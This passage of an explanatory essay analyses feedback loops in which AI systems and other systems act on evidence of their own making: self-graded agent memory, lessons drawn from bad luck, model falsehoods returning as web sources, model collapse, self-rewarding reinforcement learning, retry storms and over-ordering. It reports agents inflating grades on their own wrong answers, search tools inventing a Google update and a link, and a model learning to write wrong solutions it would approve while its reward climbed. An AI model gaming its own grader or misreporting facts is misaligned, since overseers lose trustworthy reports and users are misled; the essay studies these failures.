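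In some systems, a higher grade makes a record more likely to be retrieved. Asadolahi and colleagues model this by giving each record a weight of e^(Q/T), where Q is its grade. T is the temperature, and the lower it is, the more strongly retrieval favours high grades. An honest grader gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. If the agent instead gives its wrong answers a grade of b, and the store has W wrong records and R right ones, the wrong records' share of retrievals is

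W e^(b/T) / (W e^(b/T) + R e^(1/T))

Take 10 wrong records, 90 right ones and a temperature of 0.5. With honest grades, the wrong records' share is

10 / (10 + 90 × 7.39) ≈ 1.5%

If the agent gives its wrong answers 0.8, the share becomes

(10 × 4.95) / (10 × 4.95 + 90 × 7.39) ≈ 6.9%

The mistakes are now retrieved almost five times as often, but their 6.9% share is still less than the 10% they would get if retrieval ignored the grades. Even if the agent gave every wrong answer full marks, their share would only reach 10%. In this formula, inflated grades can cancel the benefit of grading, but they can't make retrieval worse than random choice.

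Grades can also matter after retrieval, if the agent sees them and trusts highly graded records more. Asadolahi and colleagues tested this with an agent that turned 1,534 questions into database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved its records of the four most similar past tasks, regardless of grade, and read the grades too. It had marked 90% of its right queries as right, but also 76% of its wrong ones. It failed on 32% of questions when none of the four records was a wrong query marked as right, and on 61% when all four were.

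From these figures, they calculated that the loop should settle with 45% of the approved records wrong. The actual share was 42%, while their calculation without feedback gave 28%. They conclude that the loop makes the store considerably worse, but that the error rate doesn't keep rising indefinitely.

Their comparison doesn't show that the loop made the store worse. The 28% figure is based on an assumed 32% failure rate for an agent unaffected by bad records, but the same agent failed on 47.6% of questions when it had no memory. If the agent without memory had graded its answers in the same way, 43% of the ones it approved would have been wrong, even with no loop. Questions that resemble past failures are probably harder, which would explain why the agent did so well when its retrieved records were clean. The link between bad records and failure held within each of the benchmark's three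 difficulty levels, but questions at the same level can still differ a lot in difficulty.

Changing the grades gives more direct evidence that the inflated grades reduced accuracy. When Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grades of suspect records and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%.

### Lessons from bad luck

An agent can also record an outcome correctly and learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose a tool has worked in 216 of its last 240 runs, or 90%, and then fails once by chance. Its success rate falls to 89.6%, which is no reason to switch to a tool that works 60% of the time. But an agent that writes a lesson after every failure may advise itself to switch.

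*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on eleven models with 256 invented tasks. Each task offered a better tool, which succeeded 80% to 93% of the time, and a worse one, which succeeded 50% to 70% of the time. A model read an account of a previous run and wrote a lesson from it, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new session of the same model then read the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run, and one saved note before choosing a tool. Nakayashiki registered the design and analysis before collecting the data.

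After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases if the saved note was the lesson from that failure. With either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run, the rate was 0.4%. The lesson contained no observation that the new session didn't already have, so it should have had a likelihood ratio of 1. It had little effect by itself, since the same lesson led to the worse tool only 0.2% of the time when the previous run had succeeded. The models chose the worse tool more often when they read about the failure and also read a lesson drawn from it, much like the warehouse manager who read the driver's report again in an email.

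The effect was 4 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent, and 18 points when it didn't. Without that statement, switching tools is less clearly a mistake, because a recent failure could mean that the tool has just broken. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, clearly showed the effect, which was 35 points in one of them. For the other five, which were Claude and GPT models, the effect was estimated to be below 10 points.

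By contrast, when the worse tool worked by luck, the lesson from that run made almost no difference to the agent's next choice.

In the experiment, a model read one lesson once, and nobody ran the tools. In a longer loop, an agent that switched to the worse tool would soon see it fail, and those failures would be outside evidence against its lesson. The agent would also stop collecting new evidence about the better tool, as the police department did about the district it had stopped patrolling.

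### How a deleted rule can come back

Suppose a shopping agent has saved the rule "buy the first result in the right colour". It follows the rule on twenty tasks and saves a log of each. Somebody then deletes the rule because it ignores size, but the logs remain, and the agent follows the rule in all twenty. The next time it searches its logs for useful habits, it may find this one and save the rule again.

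*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. One rule made the agent behave the same way in all twenty logs, although they look like separate examples. Deleting the rule removes the most obvious sign of where the behaviour came from.

The logs may also record whether each customer got what they asked for, which is outside evidence. If most of the purchases were wrong, the agent has good reason not to relearn the rule. The agent is more likely to relearn it if size rarely mattered on those twenty tasks, or if the logs don't record the results reliably.

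Wang and colleagues found statistical associations between earlier rules and the rules that agents later derived from their logs. These associations are consistent with old rules influencing the logs and, through them, the new rules. They don't prove it, because a model may make the same mistake twice when it reads similar logs, even if no old rule influenced them. A direct test would delete the rule and give the agent logs of the same tasks done without it. If the agent derived the rule again just as often, the rule's influence on the old logs would not be the cause.

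They also compared agents that saved their rules with agents that wrote a rule for one task and then discarded it. The agents that discarded their rules did better in all four comparisons. The largest difference was for Llama 4 Scout on simulated household tasks, where it succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its rules and 26.7% when it saved them. This is evidence that saved rules did harm, but it doesn't measure relearning, because both kinds of agent kept their logs.

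### When self-graded memory helps

Agents with memory still often do better than agents without it. In the database test, the agent that graded its own work answered 54.0% of questions correctly, compared with 52.4% for the same agent without memory. The difference is about 25 questions out of 1,534, which is roughly the margin of error Asadolahi and colleagues give for a similar comparison on a single run. They also acknowledge reported gains from ReasoningBank, which learns from successes and failures it has judged itself.

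Their explanation is that self-graded memory helps when answers that look right to the agent usually are right. In the database test, the agent approved 90% of its right queries and 76% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. By Bayes' rule, an approval therefore raised the chance that a query was right only from 54% to 58%. If the agent had approved 30% of its wrong queries, the ratio would have been 3 and the chance 78%.

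The agent's initial accuracy also matters. In one set of 300 factual answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 144, and only 15 of those were correct. An agent that relied on the approved answers would mostly be reading its own mistakes.

What the agent saves makes a difference too. Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations of model and task, with a standard agent called ReAct as the one without memory:

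| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules it has inferred | 49.0% |
| Rules and logs | 49.3% |
| Logs of its actions and their results | 53.5% |

Agents that kept only rules or only logs beat the agent without memory in all nine combinations. This is stronger evidence for memory in general than for self-grading, because the simulated tasks have a definite success or failure. Logs probably helped more than rules because they include what the shop or the simulator returned after each action, while a rule contains only the agent's interpretation. Adding rules to the logs lowered the average by about four points.

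## Can a model's false statement return to it as a source or as training data?

The owner of an agent's memory store can list everything the agent put into it, but once a model's statement is on a public website, people and programs can copy it without saying where it came from.

People misled themselves in this way long before language models existed. In 2009 someone edited the Wikipedia article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, to give its release year as 1991. The BBC repeated the date in 2011. Wikipedia's editors then had a normally reliable source for 1991, which made the error hard to remove, even though primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* also gives 1989. Editors restored the correct year only after a television station used the watch as an example of circular sourcing in 2019, which gave them a news article to cite.

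If the BBC took its date from Wikipedia, it would have printed whatever date Wikipedia gave, so its agreement with Wikipedia had a likelihood ratio of 1. A language model's statement can return as a source in the same way if someone publishes it, a search tool finds the page, and a model then cites the page.

### References to papers that nobody wrote

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors and titles. Counting them in published work is a convenient way to measure how often a model's falsehoods get into print, because even someone who doesn't know the subject can check whether a paper exists.

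Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* covers a study by Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia University of papers in PubMed, a database of medical research. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024.

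Some computer science conferences have higher rates. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting machine-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 of the papers (about 1%), although three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked 17,842 papers from three conference series on language research in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained an invented reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, where they made up about 3.6% of the papers. A feature in Nature (2026) also reports a sharp rise among nearly 18,000 conference papers, but it seems to describe the same study, so it probably isn't further evidence.

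The audits used different methods, so the rise within PubMed is better evidence than any comparison between fields. The counts also depend heavily on checking references by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers research on computing education, found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors or mismatches between databases. Only 30, in 14 papers, contained invented information. An invented reference doesn't prove that a model wrote it, though it's hard to think of another cause for a tenfold rise in three years.

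These audits count the papers that contain an invented reference. The error would spread only if later authors copied the reference from those papers or a model learned it from them. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that models trained on such papers may reproduce the references, but it does not measure this.

A deliberate hoax shows that invented research can collect citations. In early 2024, a team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up a skin disease called bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine reports that they described it in two blog posts and in two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. Within weeks, according to Futurism, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers in India then cited the papers in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their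 article after the hoax came out. The hoaxers wrote their papers to be found, so we can't use the case to estimate how often a model's accidental inventions attract citations.

### How many sources are machine-written?

Perplexity, ChatGPT with web search, and Google's AI Overviews search the web and have a language model write an answer from the pages they find. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four tools cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them, and the detection program Pangram classified 3,056 of those, or 16%, as machine-written.

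They treat 16% as a lower bound. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts that people wrote before 2022, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the true share would be about 23%. That correction is rough, because nobody confirmed that a machine wrote all 105 articles. Pangram may also flag the work of people who only used a model to tidy up their grammar.

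More than a quarter of Copilot's sources were machine-written, compared with about 15% of Gemini's and less than 10% of Perplexity's and ChatGPT's. Machine-written pages can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether these were. They searched 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that AI had been used and found none, so a model that reads one of these pages gets no warning about where the text came from. Another 28 flagged pages came from a self-described "AI-powered research tool", so those citations were probably to answers that another model had written.

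Machine-written text may make up a larger share of search tools' sources than of the relevant pages on the web, because some search tools seem to favour its style. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reviews experiments in which neural retrievers, programs that rank passages by their meaning, sometimes ranked a machine-written passage above a human one that meant much the same. Earlier researchers suggested that retrievers resemble language models in their design, or that they favour text that is easy to predict. The paper instead attributes the preference to accidental features of style in the examples used to train retrievers. Retrievers learn to treat those features as signs of relevance, and machine-written text has more of them.

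There is also some evidence of a preference for machine-written pages in a real product. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues, who examined what Google's AI Overviews cited on questions where a bad answer could harm someone's health or finances. The Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers allowed for how highly each page ranked in the search. Because ranking alone doesn't explain the difference, a retriever that didn't favor machine-written pages might not remove it.

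### Has a false statement come full circle?

The best-documented cases of falsehoods passing between models and the web are several invented Google core updates that have circulated. Core updates are periodic changes to Google's ranking system, and website owners follow them closely because they can reduce their traffic.

In *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray (lilyraynyc) describes asking Perplexity in 2025 for the latest news in her field. The answer described a "Perspective" core update that had never happened and cited articles on two agency blogs, both of which she judged to be machine-written. A search tool clearly retrieved a false page and a model cited it, but it is unknown which model invented the update. Ray's working theory of how it spread is that one machine-written article contains an invented detail, automated sites copy it, and the copies then look like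 agreement.

The origin is clearer in a case from March 2026. *Search Tools Fight Spam and Fake News* (Denis, 2026) reports that Jon Goodey was using Perplexity to research a newsletter when it described a Google core update that didn't exist and invented a link to an article about it. Goodey noticed the error but published the story anyway, as a test. Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It's Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* reports that his newsletter reached the first page of Google's results and that AI Overviews presented the update as fact. ChatGPT also repeated it. Other websites then published longer versions with new technical details, such as a "Gemini 4.0 Semantic Filter". Goodey admitted the test on 17 March, and Google released a real core update ten days later, which added to the confusion.

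Ray had run a similar test in January 2026, with a machine-written article about another invented update. She added a line to the article saying that Google had approved the update between slices of leftover pizza. Within 24 hours, AI Overviews was repeating both the update and the pizza detail, although her site was the only source. ChatGPT also repeated the claim but noted that it didn't match Google's formal announcements.

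| Falsehood | Who or what invented it | Who first published it | Which tools repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perspective" update, 2025 | Probably a language model, but nobody knows which | Unknown; Perplexity cited two agency blogs | Perplexity, and later ChatGPT and Google |
| January 2026 update | Ray, with a language model | Ray, as a test | AI Overviews, ChatGPT |
| March 2026 update | Perplexity | Goodey, as a test | AI Overviews, ChatGPT |
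| Bixonimania, 2024 | Researchers | The same researchers, as a test | Gemini, ChatGPT |

None of these cases shows a falsehood returning to the system that invented it. Goodey's comes closest, but his story went from Perplexity to Google and OpenAI, and only because someone who knew it was false published it. The invented references show that people also publish models' falsehoods without noticing, and the 2025 update shows a tool citing a false page that nobody is known to have planted. So each step has happened, but no one has traced a single accidental falsehood through all of them.

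Such a falsehood spreads if each false page leads, on average, to more than one new false page. Suppose search tools repeat a false page in 2,000 answers, and people or automated sites turn one answer in 1,000 into a new page. Each false page then leads to two more, which is a loop gain of 2. If only one answer in 4,000 becomes a new page, the gain is 0.5 and the falsehood dies out. None of these studies measured how often search tools repeat a false page or how often those answers become new pages.

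In another such test, a BBC journalist invented a ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Google's tools repeated it, and Google attributed the failure to "data voids", subjects on which the web contains very little. On such a subject, there may be only one page for a tool to find. A false claim about the capital of France would appear alongside millions of correct pages, so its gain should be much lower. The danger is greatest for recent events and obscure topics, which are also what people most need to search for.

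### Citing itself and citing another model

When a model retrieves its own statement from somebody else's website, the copy adds no evidence that the statement is true. If another model wrote the page independently, the page is outside evidence, but it may be weak, because models trained on much the same text tend to make some of the same mistakes.

Suppose a model is right about 80% of yes-or-no claims, and after making one it finds a page that agrees. As with the two doctors, the claim is still 80% likely to be true if the page is a copy, and 94% likely if the page's author is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. Now suppose the author is another model that is also 80% accurate but shares 60% of the first model's mistakes. It agrees 90% of the time when the first model is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability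 that the claim is true from 80% to only 86%.

The two situations also need different checks. With a perfect record of everything the model had ever written, we could identify the copy of its own answer, but we would not catch the other model's page. To judge how much that page should count as evidence, we would need to compare the two models' mistakes on questions with known answers.

Two models can make the same mistake without forming a feedback loop. If both misdate a battle, their agreement doesn't make either one more wrong. A loop begins if one model reads the other's pages and becomes more likely to repeat the wrong date, and the other model later reads those repetitions. Allaham and Diakopoulos' 16% figure doesn't show which of these is happening, because Pangram estimates whether a machine wrote a page, but not which model wrote it or what that model had read.

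### Refitting a bell curve

A model can also take in its own statements without searching, if its developers train it or its successor on text it wrote. The simplest version of this loop replaces the language model with a bell curve, which is defined by only its centre and its variance, a measure of how widely the values spread.

Measure the heights of 100 people and fit a bell curve to them. Then draw 100 imaginary heights from the curve, discard the real ones, fit a new curve to the imaginary ones, and repeat. The standard method sets the curve's variance to the average squared distance between the values and their own average. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the centre of the curve it came from. With n values, the fitted variance is therefore, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true one. After T rounds

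expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^T

With 100 values and 100 rounds, this is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37% of the original variance.

A few unusually wide curves pull that average up, and in half of all runs the variance falls below about 13%. If real heights have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 7 cm, the typical final curve has one of about 2.6 cm, so it shows people as much closer in height than they are. The curve's centre also drifts, with a root-mean-square error of 5.6 cm.

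Nobody made a mistake at any step. If one curve's centre is 1 cm too high, the next curve's centre will also be 1 cm too high on average, so the loop gain is exactly 1, as in the urn model with equal crime rates. Each new sample also adds its own random error. Larger samples slow the process but don't stop it. With 10,000 values per round, the expected variance takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its original value.

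A language model can lose facts that few texts mention. If a fact appears in 1% of texts, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 texts will not mention it. A model trained only on that sample cannot recover the fact, so rare truths tend to disappear before common errors do.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) originated this analysis of the effect now known as model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) extends their derivation and proves that collapse is unavoidable if each generation's samples completely replace the real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds two causes besides random sampling. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to two separate groups, and the training procedure can introduce its own bias.

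### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't have to throw the real data away. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) credits them with showing that a model's error on new cases stays under control if each round's data join everything collected before. Another option is to add some fresh real data in every round. The effect of each choice on the bell curve can be calculated exactly:

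| Data used for each fit | Expected variance after 100 rounds | Expected variance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 values from the latest curve | 37% | 0% |
| 99 from the latest curve and 1 new real value | 68% | 66% |
| 90 from the latest curve and 10 new real values | 95% | 95% |
| All earlier values, plus 100 from the latest curve | 98% | 98% |

Fresh data lower the loop gain, the fraction of an error that returns in the next round. If 10% of each sample is real data, 90% of an error in the centre returns each round, so less than a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds.

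Keeping every round's values limits the error in a different way, since real values make up only 1% of the collection by the hundredth round. Values from the early curves, which were nearly right, stay in the collection, and the new values in round T are only one part in T of the total, so each new error counts for less than the one before. The squared errors in the curve's centre add up roughly as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, whereas under full replacement each early round would add nearly 1.

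But adding the generated values makes the estimate less accurate than the original 100 people's measurements alone would have made it. After 100 rounds, the collection contains 10,000 values, yet its centre is only about as accurate as the average of 61 real ones.

Researchers disagree about how much generated data is safe. *Context Collapse* reports a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) disputes the idea that collapse is inevitable unless the generated share shrinks to almost nothing, and cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues against it. The bell curve example supports part of each position, because keeping the old data prevents the error from growing without limit but doesn't turn generated values into new information.

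Later work has also found limits to the reply. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided each round has enough samples. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly, though it describes these as artificial. *Model non-collapse* (2025) mentions an analysis in which accumulating loops eventually degenerate if no fresh real data arrive. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when developers keep collecting real data, collapse doesn't occur as long as the new real data have more than a certain weight. It also cites experiments in which a modest amount of generated data improved the final model.

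Machine-written text is unlikely to completely replace human writing in the training of language models. *Position* points out that the leading AI companies have already collected the human-written web and can keep using it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treats retaining real data as one of the main ways to limit the damage. An archive from 2022 will keep a model from forgetting rare facts about the Middle Ages, but it contains nothing about later events, such as whether Google changed its rankings last March. For new subjects, a model depends on new pages, and some of those are machine-written.

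No one has yet traced a falsehood from a model's answer into a training set and then into a later model's answer. Ray writes that pages about the invented 2025 update are now part of the training data. This is plausible, but her evidence is that AI tools still describe the update, and tools that search the web could be finding the old pages. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask newer models about the update with search switched off and compare their answers with those of models trained before it was invented.

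### Rewarding the most common answer

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on its own judgement. In reinforcement learning, they usually reward a model when its answer matches a known solution. If no solution is available, they can have the model answer the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward every attempt that agrees with it. The reward is then based entirely on the model's own answers.

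This can raise accuracy for a while. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions many times each. On 70 of them, its most common answer is right and appears in 60% of attempts. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one only 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will score 70%. *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim of the method as making a single attempt as good as a vote among many.

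The model has learned no new answers, and it has lost the right answers it occasionally gave to the 30 difficult questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the favoured answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. This loop systematically enlarges whatever lead an answer already has, as did the agent that read three records and followed the majority, whereas the bell curve's errors drifted at random.

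On that account alone, accuracy should rise to 70% and stay there, but in practice it can fall. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics with this reward. The accuracy of the models' majority answers peaked early and then dropped sharply, especially on harder questions. A method that also used rephrased versions of the questions stayed stable.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes how a model can perform worse after training than before. By step 846 of training on science problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model was giving the final answer "0" to unrelated questions. In its working, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and on another problem it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It still answered "0" to both, and it received the full reward because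 all its other attempts had also given "0".

My arithmetic of 70 and 30 questions can't produce this outcome, because it treats every question separately.

A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit that earns rewards on one question can spread to the rest. The model can most reliably agree with itself by giving the same answer to every question.

Not every run ends like this. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority votes can replace checked answers, and describes as unsettled the wider question of when training without correct answers works. It also notes that some reported gains may have other causes. For instance, a model may have seen the test questions during earlier training, and some models have improved even when their rewards were unrelated to correctness. An early rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the votes were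 informative.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a related reward, in which a model judges its own solutions instead of taking a vote. Accuracy rose strongly at first. Much later in training, it fell abruptly while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Including known answers for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. Developers can also stop training when accuracy begins to fall, but to detect the fall they need a separate set of questions with known answers, which is again outside evidence.

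## How does a system over-commit resources because of its own activity?

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself becomes overconfident in its answers. A similar mistake makes a system commit too much computing time, stock or money: it treats the results of its own earlier activity as a sign that it needs to do more. The police department in the urn model did this when it sent patrols where earlier patrols had found crime, and a web service, a manufacturer or an agent can do the same.

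Extra activity can occur without any mistake about evidence. If a post office closes for a week, its staff will have a week's letters to sort when it reopens, and that extra load is real.

### Requests that keep coming back

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a client, such as a phone app, gets no answer in time, it sends its request again, up to three attempts in total. If a fault briefly leaves every attempt unanswered, the 700 new requests each second lead to as many as 2,100 attempts. When the fault ends, the server may still face twice the load it can handle, although users are making no more new requests than before.

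Whether the overload lasts depends on which attempts the server answers. If it could still answer 1,000 clients a second before they gave up, it would soon catch up, because a client stops trying once it has an answer. But many servers work through a queue in order. If the queue takes longer than clients will wait, every answer goes to a client that has already given up. The server then runs at full capacity without serving any client, and it keeps receiving 2,100 attempts a second.

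Most overloaded servers answer some requests in time. Let u be the number they answer in time each second and q the chance that any one attempt fails. A client sends a second attempt only if the first fails, and a third only if the first two fail. So once the numbers have settled

u = 700 × (1 − q³)

attempts per second = 700 × (1 + q + q²)

| Requests answered in time each second | Attempts each second |
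|---|---|
| 0 | 2,100 |
| 400 | 1,626 |
| 600 | 1,257 |
| 676 | 1,000 |

Retries keep a server overloaded when it answers 600 requests a second in time, only 100 fewer than its users want. It recovers if it can answer more than about 676 a second. A lower normal load also helps. With 300 new requests a second, even three attempts at each would total only 900, so the server could recover from any brief fault by itself.

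*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave engineers a common framework for failures like this one. The trigger, here the brief fault, first overloads the system. The sustaining effect, here the retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) quotes the paper's view that the root cause is the sustaining loop, because many different triggers can lead to the same failure. If engineers fix only the fault, another trigger can still overload the service and set off the retries.

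*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains that a sustaining effect can either add work, as retries do, or reduce the system's capacity. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which retries were the most common sustaining effect and contributed to more than half of the failures. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were metastable. The researchers chose the 22 failures because they fit the pattern, so the sample can show what sustains such failures but not what proportion of all outages are metastable.

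A client treats the lack of an answer as evidence that its request was lost. This is often correct, and the client should then resend the request. In a retry storm, though, the answer is late because clients have already sent so many attempts. The company makes a related mistake if it counts 2,100 attempts as 2,100 requests. Buying enough servers to handle them all would end the storm but leave the company with three times the capacity its users need.

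### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted until the following afternoon. Two copies of a program that maintains network addresses interfered with each other. One copy checked that its list of addresses was the newest, but it was then delayed and ended up replacing a newer list with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database service DynamoDB without an address. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB.

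Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but customers still couldn't start new virtual machines. Every physical server that runs these machines needs a lease, a record that a management program regularly renews, and many leases had expired during the fault. The program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out, and it then queued more attempts. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the computers running the program, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28, three hours after the fault had ended.

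The program's information about all of this was accurate. The leases had expired, and it had to renew them. Its retries made a large job impossible to finish, but they did not inflate its estimate of the job's size.

The next delay came from a backlog of network settings, which AWS had to send to all the machines that had started or stopped during the outage. Clearing it took until 10:36 a.m. The summary doesn't describe any loop at this stage.

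The service that distributes traffic between machines regularly checks whether they are healthy and removes those that fail. That morning, it put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the machines were healthy, so the service removed them, and put them back when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service.

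| Stage of the outage | What the system responded to | Was it misread evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing leases | Leases that had expired | No, extra load made worse by retries |
| Sending network settings | A backlog of real changes | No, extra load |
| First failed health checks | Machines it had put into service too early | Yes, it took a missing connection for a faulty machine |
| Delayed health checks | A checking system overloaded by its own changing results | Yes, it took its own delays for a loss of healthy capacity |

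At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removals and brought the healthy machines back. AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors an hour before the network delays ended. If so, the harm came mostly from how the service responded to the failed checks rather than the delays themselves. But elsewhere in the summary, AWS says the errors ended at 2:09 p.m., when it switched the automatic removals back on, so the timing isn't conclusive.

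The account comes from the company responsible and gives no counts of requests or retries, so the loop gain can't be calculated from it. It does show that the effects that sustained the failure needed separate repairs, since restoring DynamoDB fixed neither the leases nor the health checks.

### Ordering more than you need

A manufacturer can mistake its customers' fear of a shortage for demand. Suppose ten shops each need 120 games consoles, but the manufacturer can make only 1,000 and shares them out in proportion to orders. If every shop orders 120, each gets 100. If one shop orders 144 instead, it gets about 118 and the other nine get about 98 each. The others have the same reason to order more than they need. If all ten order 240, each still gets 100, but the manufacturer now has orders for 2,400 consoles when the shops need 1,200.

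If the manufacturer builds enough factories to make 2,400 units, the shortage ends. The shops can then cancel the half of their orders that they never needed.

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, 1997) analyses this kind of rationing as a game. It proves that a profit-maximising shop will order more when it expects rationing than when supply is certain. Orders can therefore mislead a supplier even if buyers neither panic nor miscalculate. The paper treats rationing as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders to a supplier vary more than the sales they are meant to cover. The other causes are forecasts based on recent orders, ordering in large batches, and changing prices.

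Orders are normally good evidence of what buyers need. But when a manufacturer rations supply in proportion to orders, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. If the manufacturer keeps treating orders as evidence of need, it mistakes its customers' response to its own rule for market demand.

Delivery times can turn this into a loop even if every buyer tries to order the right amount. Suppose a supplier makes 1,000 units a week and its buyers use 900. For each extra week of waiting, buyers need another 900 units on order to avoid running out. Those orders lengthen the queue by 0.9 weeks, so the loop gain is 0.9, and an initial delay of one week grows to ten weeks. If the buyers add 20% to be safe, each extra week of waiting adds 1,080 units to the queue, and the gain is 1.08. The wait then keeps growing for as long as buyers respond in the same way.

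The network equipment maker Cisco took a charge of about $2.25 billion for excess inventory in the quarter that ended in April 2001. Parts had been scarce during the preceding boom, and some customers had reportedly ordered the same equipment from more than one supplier, intending to keep whichever delivery came first. When the boom ended, Cisco's sales fell by about 30% in a single quarter.

The charge reflects more than duplicate orders. Many telephone and internet companies ran out of money that year, so Cisco also lost orders from customers who had meant to buy everything they asked for. To separate duplicate orders from these lost sales, we would need to know how much equipment each customer had planned to install before the crash. The case does show that buying parts based on orders customers can cancel can be expensive.

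### Do language models throw good money after bad?

After a project fails, people sometimes invest more in it if they chose it themselves than if somebody else did. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. The failure is evidence that more money won't be well spent, and the amount already spent is no reason to expect otherwise.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test of over-commitment. The model played a financial executive who invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done over five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. After bad results, it gave an average of $4.65 million to the division it had chosen, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the first choice. People in the original experiment, by contrast, invested most in a failing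 division when they had chosen it themselves.

The same model behaved differently when two instances discussed the investment. As equals, they favoured the failing division in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one instance had the final say and the other only advised. But the table also gives these same percentages as each group's average share of money allocated to the consumer products division. It gives the average for the two groups together as 48.7%, when groups of almost equal size should average about 73%. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the result is weak evidence that discussion makes models escalate.

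In the last version, the model played an executive who had supported a failing division for more than twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on that division, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But someone with those stock options has a selfish reason to support the division whatever its prospects. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison in which the executive faced the same pressures but had not supported the division before, so the model may just have been acting as such an executive would.

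*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no such effect in gpt-oss-120B, a large open model from OpenAI. The result was the same whether the prompt named the psychology experiment or presented it as an ordinary task, and whether the scenario came from a textbook or was new. Bose also cites measurements on eight other models in which the effect was weak or negligible.

So there is little evidence that a model on its own escalates when a prompt clearly tells it that a project has failed. An agent at work has a harder task, because it has to notice the failure among many other results and change direction without being asked.

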